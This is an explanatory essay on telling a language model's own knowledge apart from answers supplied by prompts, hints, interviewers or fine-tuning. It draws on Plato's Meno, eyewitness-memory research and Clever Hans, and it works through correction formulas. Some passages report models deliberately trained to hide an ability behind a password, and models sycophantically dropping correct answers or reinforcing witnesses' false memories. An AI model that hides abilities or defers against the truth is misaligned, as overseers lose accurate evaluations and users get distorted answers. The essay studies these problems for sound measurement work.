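# How to Tell What a Language Model Knows from What the Questioning Supplied

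## What elicitation is and how it can supply an answer

Elicitation means bringing out what someone already knows. Examiners do it with students, and police officers with witnesses. Researchers now do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out what they know and can do. A method strong enough to draw out an answer may also supply one, and the two kinds of answer look the same.

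An early case is Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue written in about 385 BCE. Socrates wants to show that what people call learning is really recollection of things the soul already knew. He draws a square with two-foot sides, and so an area of four square feet, for a slave boy from Meno's household and asks how long the side of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says the side would be twice as long. Socrates draws that square and has him count its area, which is sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine square feet, and admits that he does not know. In W.R.M. Lamb's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924), Socrates tells Meno that he is "not teaching the boy anything, but merely asking him each time".

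After mostly exposing the boy's mistakes, Socrates changes his questions. He puts four of the original squares together into one big square and asks whether a line from corner to corner cuts each of them in half. The boy says yes. Four such lines enclose a tilted square in the middle, and Socrates asks how large it is. The boy does not understand, so Socrates takes him through the count. The tilted square contains four halves, the original contains two, and four is twice two, so the tilted square measures eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original. Plato has Meno agree at the end that the boy's opinions "were all his own".

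Many readers have disagreed with Meno. Bertrand Russell complained of "leading questions which any judge would disallow" (quoted in Tomin, 2016, *Bertrand Russell on the Theory of Recollection in Plato's Phaedo and Meno*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Plato's *Meno* concedes that Socrates eventually shows the boy the answer in the form of a question, but considers it more important that the boy works through the reasoning and sees that the answer follows from things he already believed. Marshall (2019), in *Socrates' defensible devices in Plato's Meno*, grants that Socrates hands people premade arguments piece by piece, but argues that a teacher may sometimes do well to take that risk.

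These are good defences of the exchange as a lesson, but they don't support Socrates' claim about where the answer came from. The boy could already count, halve and follow an argument, but his two wrong answers and his confession of ignorance suggest that the idea of drawing the diagonal was not his. Socrates did ask whether anyone had ever taught the boy geometry, and Meno, in whose house the boy grew up, said that no one had. That addresses earlier lessons, but not the one Socrates had just given the boy in front of Meno.

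Modern researchers have repeated the lesson. *From ancient Greece to modern education* (Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, 2011) found that most present-day participants made the same mistakes as the boy, and that almost half could not double a square of a different size after following every question. For *Producing or reproducing reasoning* (2017), Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman gave a version of the lesson to 41 teenagers at a science camp in Patagonia, while 40 others did a quiet activity. Everyone in the taught class got the problem wrong the first two times it came up, but 78% answered the lesson's last question correctly. The researchers then set the problem again without the leading questions. Excluding the nine taught pupils who had missed the last question, 57% of the taught class solved it, compared with none of the untaught class.

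So the questions alone lead most people who lack the answer to a correct reply, and the boy's success is about what we would expect if he had never known it. Socrates could reply that the teenagers were recollecting too, but then no experiment of this kind could count against his theory, because if everybody already has the geometry, there is nobody without it to compare the boy with.

### Models and what they hold

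A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It writes by adding a word and repeating this step. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes. Training sets these numbers, and a large model has billions of them. The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, which changes its weights.

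A prompt does not change a model's weights, so a tester can ask a question with a hint and then, in a fresh conversation, ask the same model without it. Socrates could not do this with the boy, because nobody could examine him again as if he had not had the lesson. After fine-tuning, a tester can make this comparison only with a saved copy of the old weights.

For models, elicitation means any procedure meant to bring out what they know or can do, such as a prompt, an interview, fine-tuning, or a tool that reads their internal states. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute says these experiments are designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. Its examples include prompts that break a task into parts, access to the internet, and picking the best of several attempts. It reports that such techniques can improve performance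 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Unlocking and enhancing are different, but the institute has a good reason to treat them together. It wants to know what a criminal could achieve with a model, and criminals also have internet access, so it tests the model with its tools. Anyone who wants to know what the model itself knows has to exclude the tools.

A capability is something a model can do under a stated procedure, including any tools the procedure allows. Knowledge is narrower and means information about the right answer that the model itself holds. Latent knowledge is knowledge the model does not state when asked directly. The target model is the one whose knowledge or ability is in question. Supplied information is information about the right answer that reaches the result through the procedure rather than from the target model.

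### Cues and content

Some help is harmless. A cue helps only someone who already holds the knowledge, while content helps anyone.

The classic demonstration of a cue is in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, by Tulving and Pearlstone (1966). They played lists of words to 929 high-school students around Toronto, with a category name before each word or group of words, such as "four-footed animals" before "cow" and "rat". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered with the category names in front of them, and half did so without the names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 126%, or nearly 20 words. Those extra words had been in memory all along. In the paper's terms, they were "available" but not "accessible" without the names.

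But a student who reads "four-footed animals" might write "cow" without remembering it from the list. To estimate how much such guesses helped, Tulving and Pearlstone used existing records of which words people think of when they hear a category name. On one of the 24-word lists, the students given category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Based on those records, guessing should have added about 0.16 correct words. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words. The estimate is rough, but the difference is large enough to show that the names worked mainly as memory cues.

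They would not have done so with every category. If the category had been "parents" and the word "mother", the category name would have given away half the answer. Whether a hint is a cue or content depends on the item, and often it is partly both.

A prompt that seems only to cue what a model has learned can also supply the answer. For *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three chatbots and found none in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. In a separate test, the chatbots produced such solutions on request in 80% to 87% of trials. Shigemura concludes that they had the content and withheld it. That may well be right, since chatbots were surely trained on text about miracles. But the test is poor evidence for it, because one of the prompts asked for examples "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained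 coincidence". A program with no other information could have passed by repeating those words.

### Two opposite errors

A tester can miss an ability that a model has. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly found abilities in models that earlier tests had missed, sometimes long after release. To see which techniques find such abilities, they trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover it. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the model in which it was best hidden. A tester who tried only prompting would have concluded that this model could not do the task.

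The opposite error is to credit the model with an ability that the elicitation supplied. Hofstätter and colleagues knew the ability was there because they had hidden it themselves. With an ordinary model nobody knows, and good results after fine-tuning may mean that the training examples taught the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that accuracy can rise with training in both cases, so the rise alone does not show whether the ability was already there.

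Using more hints, attempts and training examples tends to make a procedure less likely to miss an ability the model has, but more likely to supply the answer itself. Missing an ability is the main fear when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but anyone announcing that a model has secret knowledge ought to worry that the procedure supplied it. Weakening the procedure reduces the second risk but increases the first, so it is better to keep the procedure strong and measure what it supplies.

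### The naive control

A naive control is a person or model known to lack the knowledge being tested. The tester runs a procedure P on the target model and records S_M, the share of items it gets right. The tester then runs P on the control, with the same wording, hints, answer options and number of attempts, and records the control's share, S_N. Since the control lacks the knowledge, its correct answers must come from the procedure or from luck.

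It is hard to find a language model that doesn't know the fact being tested and can serve as a control, since most models have trained on much the same text. An alternative is to keep the same model and test it on an invented fact. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for drawing judgements out of a model without any human-labelled answers. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, built pairs of poems in which only one did, and used the method to get a version of the model Llama to judge which was better. The results were no better than guessing. The paper presents this as a limitation of the method, but it is also a reassuring control, because the model could not know the preference and the method did not supply it. A test with a single invented preference is weak evidence about other tasks.

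Suppose the target scores 70% and the control 40%. The plain difference is

S_M − S_N = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30,

or 30 percentage points. As a measure of how far the target outdid the control, this assumes very little. As an estimate of how many items the target knows, it assumes that the target knew none of the items the procedure would have given away anyway.

That is seldom plausible, and the guessing-corrected share replaces it with something milder. Call the share of items the target knows k. The target gets all of those right, and on the remainder it does as well as the control, so S_M = k + (1 − k) × S_N. Solving for k gives

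k = (S_M − S_N) / (1 − S_N) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50,

or half the items. On a test of 100 items, the target knows 50, and the procedure supplies 40% of the other 50, which makes 20 more and a score of 70.

This formula assumes that the procedure gives away known and unknown items at the same rate. That assumption is often wrong, because famous facts are both widely known and easy to guess. Suppose the procedure gives away 40 items out of 100, and the target gets those right along with 30 others. The target certainly knows the 30, but it may know none of the 40 or all of them. It could therefore know anywhere from 30 to 70 items, while the formula gives 50.

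Both calculations also assume that the control uses the supplied information as well as the target does. A strong model may use a hint that a weak control misses. S_N is then too low, and the calculations count the effect of the hint as the target's knowledge. The corrected share is also sensitive to small changes in the target's score when the control does very well. With S_N at 95%, a target score of 97% gives a share of 40%, and a score of 96% gives 20%.

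Cues distort the results more, because subtraction treats a score as the sum of what the model knew and what the procedure added, and a cue adds nothing on its own. If a target answers 30% of the items unaided and 70% with a hint, while the control scores zero both times, subtraction credits the target with the full 70%. That is fair if the hint was a pure cue and the question is what the model knows, but it is far too high as a measure of what the model would have answered without help. The problem is worse when the target has partial knowledge. If it has narrowed an answer down to two names, the first letter may be enough to pick the right one, while the same letter is almost useless to a control that has no candidates. The formulas then credit the target with the whole item, although it knew only part of the answer.

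The example of Meno's boy shows how much depends on the choice of control. Someone who cannot count would fail Socrates' lesson, so a tester who subtracted that score from the boy's would credit him with knowing the whole theorem. Someone who can count and halve but has never thought of the diagonal would probably pass, as most of the teenagers in Patagonia did, and the tester would then credit the boy with little. A good control matches the target in everything except the knowledge in question. No one can match two language models that closely, but a tester can at least run both the target and the control with and without the hint. If the hint raises both scores about equally, it mostly supplies content. If it raises only the target's score, it may be a cue, or the target may be better at using hints.

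Information about the right answer can get into a result by several routes:

- The wording of a question may name the answer or take it for granted.
- A questioner who knows the answer may give it away, as happened with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums, or may keep pressing until the reply changes.
- Answer options turn recall into recognition and let guesses score.
- Repeated attempts, programs that check answers, and outside tools such as a search engine can all do part of the work.
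- Worked examples and fine-tuning can teach the ability they are meant to bring out.
- A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property such as truth from activations, may learn the answers from its labels, and a probe without labels may pick up some other property altogether.
- A verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words, may add things that it knows itself.

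## Answers carried by the wording of a question

Most questions also give some information. Someone who hears "In which year did his brother die?" learns that the man had a brother and that the brother is dead. This does no harm if the questioner only wants the year, but if the aim is to find out whether a witness or a model knew about the brother, the question has already supplied the answer. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with eyewitnesses, and they argued for years about how a leading question affects the person who hears it.

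### One verb in a question about a car crash

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film the students filled in a questionnaire, and one item asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Five groups of nine students each saw a different verb in that question. Speed estimates averaged 40.8 mph with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted".

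The verb influenced the students' speed estimates much more than the true speed did. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph.

A student who hesitates between 30 and 40 mph may choose the number that better fits the verb in the question, in which case the memory of the film is unchanged. Or the verb may have changed the memory, so that the student now recalls a worse crash. To find out, Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 of them about speed with "smashed" and 50 with "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, without showing the film again, they asked everyone whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed.

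Those six people reported glass without any suggestion about the speed, so they are the baseline. "Smashed" added about ten people in fifty to that number, and "hit" added about one. Loftus and Palmer concluded that witnesses merge what they saw with what they learned from the question, and later cannot tell the two apart. The glass question doesn't quite prove this, because a student who remembered the word "smashed" could have worked out that there was probably glass without any change to their memory of the film.

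### Does a misleading question damage the memory?

In 1978 Loftus and colleagues ran what became the standard misinformation experiment. People watch slides in which a car stops at a stop sign. They then read an account of the slides, and some people's version mentions a yield sign instead. Finally, they choose which of the two signs they saw. Misled people choose the stop sign less often than the others do. One interpretation was that the misinformation had overwritten the original memory.

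McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the score would drop even if nobody's memory had suffered. Suppose that 40 people in 100 remember the stop sign whatever they read afterwards. In the group that read nothing misleading, the other 60 guess and 30 of them are right, so 70 people answer correctly. In the misled group, the same 40 remember, but perhaps 30 of the other 60 recall the yield sign from the account and choose it. The remaining 30 guess and 15 are right, so 55 people answer correctly. The misled group scores 15 points lower even though it has lost no memories. Some people may also remember both signs and trust the written account over what they saw, or give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

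They solved this by dropping the suggested item from the test. In their slides a man had, for example, a hammer, which the misleading account called a wrench. The usual test offers a hammer and a wrench, while the modified test offers a hammer and a screwdriver. On the modified test, people who never noticed the hammer have to guess, whatever they have read, and people who remember the hammer but had deferred to the account can no longer pick the wrench. Over six experiments, misled people got 37% right on the usual test, and people who weren't misled got 72%. On the modified test, misled people got 72% and the others 75%, so nearly all of the apparent memory loss disappeared.

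Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, accepted that there might be no impairment, but questioned whether the modified test was sensitive enough to detect any. Their doubt is reasonable, because if the account erased the memory of the hammer in 10 people out of 100, about five of them would still pick it by luck, and the score would fall by only five points. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked for a yes or no to each item separately, and misled people accepted the original item less often than the others did. But someone who has decided the tool was a wrench may reject the hammer just because there was only one tool.

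Payne, Toglia and Anastasi found stronger evidence in 1994 by pooling 44 experiments that used the modified test. Misled people scored about four percentage points lower on average than people who weren't misled. Allowing for lucky guesses, that difference would appear if about eight people in 100 had lost the memory completely, or if more people had lost part of it. Misleading information therefore probably does impair memory, but the effect is far smaller than the 35-point gap on the usual test.

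Source monitoring, a theory that Marcia Johnson and her colleagues developed, better explains most of that gap. On this view, memories don't include a record of where they came from. People infer the source from features such as vividness and visual detail, so they can mistake a wrench they read about for one they saw in a slide. In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson asked some misled people whether each item had been in the picture, and they accepted many of the suggested items. Others had to say whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither, and the error disappeared. A year later Lindsay told people that the account they had heard was wrong and that they should leave out its details. Those who had heard it right after the slides, two days before the test, still reported some of its details as things they had seen, so they can't just have been trying to please the experimenter.

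Chatbots can mislead witnesses in the same way. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The first group answered on a form, the second answered a scripted chatbot, and the third answered a chatbot running on a language model. A control group was not asked the questions. In a test right afterwards, the control group reported 10.8% of the five false details, the form group 21.6%, the scripted-chatbot group 26.8% and the language-model group 36.4%.

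The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with and reinforce whatever people answered, so it congratulated witnesses on remembering a car that never existed. The difference between the two chatbots therefore has less to do with artificial intelligence than it seems. A human interviewer with the same instructions might do as much damage, but the experiment didn't include one. A week later the language-model group was still at 36.8%, while the control group had risen to 20.4%, so the gap shrank from about 26 points to 16.

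### Wrong hints given to language models

A wrong hint doesn't change a model's weights, so its effect is limited to the conversation. When a model repeats a false suggestion within that conversation, it may not have known the correct answer, or it may have known it and deferred to the suggestion.

A question's assumptions can suggest an answer. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) describes a collection of 2,365 questions with false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" These questions easily fooled the models of the time, even though the models turned out to have the knowledge needed to object. Most of the 15 models in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) still relied on an explicit instruction to look for errors before they would point out a faulty premise. Answering such a question as if it made sense is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the premise is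 false.

Instructing a model to look for errors in a question is a flawed test, because the instruction tells the model that there may be one. If every question in the test contains an error, a model that objects to everything gets a perfect score. Testers can correct for this by giving the same instruction with error-free questions and counting how often the model objects to them.

Testers can also openly include a planted answer, right or wrong, in a question to see how often the model adopts it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. In SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, chatbots changed their answers in about 58% of cases after the user objected. They went from right to wrong in around 15% of cases and from wrong to right in around 44%. Marking only the final answers would have given the chatbots credit for the 44% they corrected with the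 user's help. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that such benchmarks fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether it names an answer. The sycophancy rate a benchmark reports depends partly on those choices.

To separate the models that knew from those that didn't, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, first asked each question without any pressure. They then objected to the answer in various ways, for instance by telling the model that it was incorrect or that most people disagreed. They used six languages and three models, two of them small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the trials divided like this:

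| Model | Right, kept answer | Right, changed it | Wrong, kept answer | Wrong, changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 32% | 8% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 28% | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61% | 19% | 6% | 14% |

Llama changed its answer in 74% of trials, but in most of those its first answer had been wrong. Pokharel and Agrawal call this "uninformed deference", which seems harsh when the user had correctly said that the answer was wrong.

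A single right answer doesn't show that a model knew it, either. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right. Llama got 50% right before any pressure, so the guessing correction from the previous section puts the share it knew at (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or a third. Per 100 questions, then, about 17 of its 50 right answers were lucky guesses. Even if Llama gave up all 17, it must also have given up 15 of the 33 answers it knew, so some models do abandon things they know.

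These objections named no alternative, so the table shows how often the models dropped an answer, not how often they adopted a suggested one. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured adoption in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They asked each question up to 100 times to see whether a model always gave the same answer. Then they let it choose from four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked whether it wanted to switch. Across four sets of medical, economics and business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% to 16.6% of the time on questions it had always answered the same way, and 16.3% to 29.9% of the time on the rest. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, at 7% against 77%.

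Consistency is better evidence of knowledge than a single right answer, but a model can be consistently wrong. Guo and colleagues did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so some of the "certain" models that switched may have gone from one wrong answer to another.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured certainty more finely, using the probability a model gives each option. Their "gap" is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by that of the suggested one. Their "push" is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and another option 10%, a gap of ln 8, or 2.08. After the user suggests the other option, the probabilities become 50% and 40%, and the gap falls to 0.22. The push is 1.86, but the model's answer stays the same. A model that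 started at 60% and 30%, a gap of 0.69, would switch under the same push. Counting only switches would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both equally.

They also included a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"), to check how much of the effect came from having the letter in the prompt. In 13 versions of small open models, deference to a claim in the prompt was present before any training as an assistant, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable source's. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects came mostly from the later training. When the objection named an alternative, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often as shaky ones. This is hard to reconcile with what Guo and colleagues found, but the models and the wording both differed, so neither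 result should be assumed to hold generally.

It is also possible to look inside. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, took science questions that a small model answered correctly alone and incorrectly after the user had stated a wrong opinion. They traced the opinion to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B the opinion reached the end of the prompt around layer 12 of the network, and the model settled on an answer from layer 17. Switching off those heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. (A stated opinion can leave traces in the activations that mislead a probe, too.)

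So the wrong opinion had not erased whatever produced the right answer. That source may not have been knowledge, because blocking the opinion would also bring back a lucky guess. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer. For as long as the conversation lasts, this suppression looks more like the impairment that psychologists were arguing about.

### Estimating knowledge with two hints

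Comparing a model's answers after a right hint and after a wrong hint can show how much it knew. The idea comes from Jacoby's process dissociation procedure (1991), which separates deliberate recollection from a feeling of familiarity. People in his experiment read some words, or solved them as anagrams, and later heard a different list. Some had to call a word "old" if it came from either part, so both recollection and familiarity would lead them to call a read word "old". Others had to call a word "old" only if they had heard it. They would reject any word they recollected reading, so if they called a read word "old", it was from familiarity alone. Subtracting the second group's rate of "old" responses to read words from the first group's gives the rate of recollection.

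For a model, let K be the share of items it knows, and h the chance that it adopts a hint on an item it doesn't know. The tester gives every item twice, in separate conversations, once with the right answer planted and once with a wrong one. With a right hint, the model is right if it knows the answer or takes the hint:

P(right) = K + (1 − K)h

With a wrong hint, a model that knows the answer ignores the hint. It gives the planted answer only if it doesn't know and takes the hint:

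P(planted) = (1 − K)h

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves K. Suppose the model is right on 80% of items with right hints and gives the planted answer on 30% with wrong ones. Then

K = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

h = 0.30 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The model knows half of the items and follows the hint on 60% of the others. A tester who gave only correct hints would have reported a score of 80%.

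Lucky guesses don't affect K much. With four options, a model that ignores the hint and guesses at random picks the right answer in one run as often as it picks the planted answer in the other, so the lucky guesses cancel out in the subtraction. They do raise h. In the example, the true rate of taking hints would be about 47%, and random guesses would make up the rest of the 60%.

A more serious problem is the assumption that h is the same for right and wrong hints. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 switched more readily to plausible suggestions, and true answers tend to be more plausible than wrong ones picked at random. Suppose a model knows half the items and, on the rest, takes 70% of right hints and 50% of wrong ones. The scores are then 0.85 and 0.25, and K comes out at 0.60 instead of 0.50. Planting wrong answers that people or models really give helps. In one of its three tests,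 *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) planted a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same problem, with its justification. A naive control provides a check because its K should be zero. If its K is 0.10, the right hints are more attractive than the wrong ones.

The formula also assumes that a model never gives up an answer it knows, which is clearly false for some models. Let y be the chance that it does when the hint is wrong. The planted answers now include some from items the model knew:

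P(planted) = Ky + (1 − K)h

If a model also adopts wrong hints on a fraction y of the items it knows, its score with right hints is unchanged, but the difference between the scores becomes K(1 − y), so the estimate of K is too low. For example, a model might know 60% of the items, adopt 50% of hints on the others, and adopt wrong hints on one in six of the items it knows. With right hints it scores 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. With wrong hints it gives the planted answer on 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 of the items. These are the same scores as in the first example, where the estimate of K was 0.50. They fit any K from 0.50 to 0.80. At K = 0.80, the model would adopt no hints on items it didn't know but would adopt wrong hints on 37.5% of those it did.

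McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test can tell these cases apart. The tester starts a new conversation, keeps the wrong hint, and takes the planted answer off the list of options. A model that knew the answer and gave way before can't give way now. With three options left, and random guesses on the items the model doesn't know,

P(right) = K + (1 − K)/3

The model should get 73% right if K is 0.60 and 67% if K is 0.50. Telling these two scores apart takes several hundred items. If the retest shows that K is 0.60, the earlier difference of 0.50 gives y = 1 − 0.50/0.60, or one in six.

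The hint in the retest should give the answer in words, since removing an option changes the letters. The tester can also give the model the three options without a hint. If the model does clearly better that way, the hint must have hindered it from choosing the right answer as well as offering a wrong one.

### Checking whether a hint gives the answer away

A useful hint doesn't state the answer but may still leak it. In the hint-leak test, a reader sees the hint and the answer options without the question. If the reader picks the right option more often than with the options alone, the hint contains part of the answer.

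Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, used this test on a small model that writes hints for questions about pictures. The hints raised the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Haiku from 78% to 84% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 83% to 91%. But the small model had learned from examples by GPT-5, which had seen the right answers while writing the examples, so the gain could have come from leaked answers.

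The researchers had a second copy of GPT-5 screen the examples for leaks and other faults, and threw out the 2.6% that still failed after revision. They also read 100 of the finished hints and found none that revealed the answer. To test for leaks, they trained small text classifiers to pick the right option out of four without seeing the picture or the question. With the options alone, the classifiers were right 25% to 27% of the time, where chance is 25%. With the hint added, they were right 22% to 30% of the time, depending on the classifier and on which model the hint was for, and no improvement was statistically significant.

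This makes it unlikely that the hints simply named the answer. It is weaker evidence against subtler leaks, because the readers were small models and some of the estimates were rough. One reader scored 30%, with a margin from 23% to 37%. Hou and colleagues also required every hint to contrast two plausible possibilities. If these had been two of the four options, with the right one always among them, a competent reader would have scored about 50%. Either the hints described the possibilities in other terms or the readers failed to make the connection. Including some hints that deliberately leak the answer would show how much these readers can catch.

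Hiding the question from the reader also hides any leak that depends on the question. Suppose the question is how many people are in a picture, the options are two, three, four and five, and the hint is "Don't overlook the child behind the chair." The hint makes two less likely, but only a reader that knows the question can tell. For questions about pictures, the tester can show the reader the question, withhold only the picture, and compare the reader's scores with and without the hint. A text-only test has no picture to withhold, and a capable reader that sees the question may already know the answer. The tester then has to use a naive control as the reader or ask about invented facts.

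## Questioners who know the answer, and pressure over many turns

A questioner who knows the answer can hint at it even when the question is worded neutrally. The hint may be a small movement, the decision to ask again, or the choice of which remark to pursue. These hints accumulate over a long conversation.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse named Hans in Berlin. Hans seemed to do sums, read, and name musical notes, mostly by tapping out numbers with a hoof. He also answered other people when von Osten was away, so it was hard to see how there could be a trick.

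In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the tests that explained the horse's performance. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that no person present could see the number. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of the 49 in which nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each test knowing the answer. Because the two kinds of test alternated, tiredness or a strange setting could not explain the failures.

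Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped.

Nobody did this on purpose. Pfungst later took the horse's place in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the same movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and very few noticed they had. In related tests, people thought of words such as "up" or "left" while he watched their heads and eyes for movements that revealed the word. Those he had told about the movements found it very difficult to suppress them, and some could hardly do it at all. A questioner's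 assurance that he gave nothing away is therefore weak evidence.

When Pfungst asked how many angles a hexagon has, Hans answered 6, then 2, then 27, each time giving the number Pfungst had in mind, even when it was wrong. Hans also got 4 of 14 calendar questions right in a series meant to be blind, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know those dates. A blind test has to keep the answer from everyone who might pass it on, not just the questioner.

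### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand or arm of a person with little or no speech while that person types. Its supporters believed it revealed unexpected literacy in people with autism. Eberlin and colleagues (1993, listed in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*) tested 21 people whose helpers could not see or hear the questions. Nobody showed unexpected ability, even after 20 hours of training.

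Wheeler and colleagues (1993), whose summary SUNY Cortland also prints, used a design that largely avoids the possible objection that the screening unsettled the clients or their helpers. They worked with 9 helpers and the 12 people at one institution who were best at the method. The client and helper each looked at a picture of a familiar object, and the client typed its name with the helper's support. The two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

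Suppose the client sees a key and the helper sees a cup. The typed word should be "key" if the client is choosing the words and "cup" if the helper is. A client who is too upset to do the task should type neither word. In the study, whenever the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the picture the helper had seen, so the helpers had been choosing the words without knowing it.

This is stronger evidence than a failure under blind conditions, because it shows where the words came from. But it doesn't show that the clients knew nothing, since someone may recognise a key and still be unable to type the word.

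### Why police line-ups should be blind

In a line-up, the police place a suspect among fillers, people they know to be innocent. The officer in charge often knows which person is the suspect. According to *Improving Eyewitness-Identification Evidence Through Double-Blind Lineup Administration*, this makes the officer more likely to behave in ways that steer the witness towards the suspect. If the witness picks the suspect, the officer may also confirm the choice, which makes the witness more confident and makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy. The officer is also more likely to treat a hesitant remark as an identification if it is about the suspect. Testers who know the right answer can similarly mark a model's vague reply as correct.

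The steering works mainly on witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler, according to Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*. This is especially damaging because the police can recognise a filler pick as an error. If 100 witnesses remember nothing and each picks one of six people at random, about 17 pick the suspect and 83 pick a filler, which is a clear warning that they are guessing. If an officer's cues then move half of those 83 to the suspect, about 59 witnesses identify him and only about 41 make a visible error. The evidence against him looks much stronger, although the witnesses still remember nothing.

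The usual remedy is to use an officer who does not know who the suspect is. *Eyewitness Identification Around the World* explains that in England the officer who supervises the line-up cannot be involved in the investigation. Small police forces may not have anyone suitable, so the Minnesota Department of Public Safety also accepts a "blinded" procedure, in which the officer knows who the suspect is but cannot see which photograph the witness is looking at. A small research team could do much the same by hiding from the questioner which version of a question the model has received.

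### Techniques from the McMartin interviews

In the 1980s, children accused staff at the McMartin Preschool in California of abusing them, and the prosecution ended in 1990 without a conviction. For *More than suggestion* (1998), Garven and colleagues took interviewing techniques from the case's transcripts and tried them on preschool children. Interviewers asked the children about a visitor to their classroom, including things he had not done. The error rate was 17% among the 30 children who heard only suggestive questions and 58% among the 36 who were questioned with the McMartin techniques.

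The McMartin techniques included social influence, such as telling a child what other children had said, and reinforcement, such as praising the expected answer. Most of the false accusations in that group therefore came from influences like these, not from the wording of the questions. A test that checks only for leading wording would miss these influences.

Researchers can study such pressure because transcripts of the interviews exist. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) analysed 54 transcripts from those two cases and a child protection service. Suggestive techniques were much more common in the daycare cases than in the child protection interviews. Researchers could not have made that comparison from a summary of what the children had said.

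### Open invitations first

The NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, is a script for interviewing children who may have been abused. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) describe it in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*. The interviewer first tells the child that it is fine to say "I don't know" or to correct the interviewer. The child then practises by describing a recent, neutral event in detail. The interviewer raises the possible abuse only after this practice, starting with the most open questions and moving to narrower ones if important details are still missing.

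The protocol's types of question also apply to a language model. Here they are in order, with examples about a treaty:

| Type | Example | What the questioner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything you know about this treaty." | The topic |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a secret clause. Tell me more about that." | The choice of which remark to pursue |
| Directive | "When did they agree on that clause?" | The kind of detail wanted |
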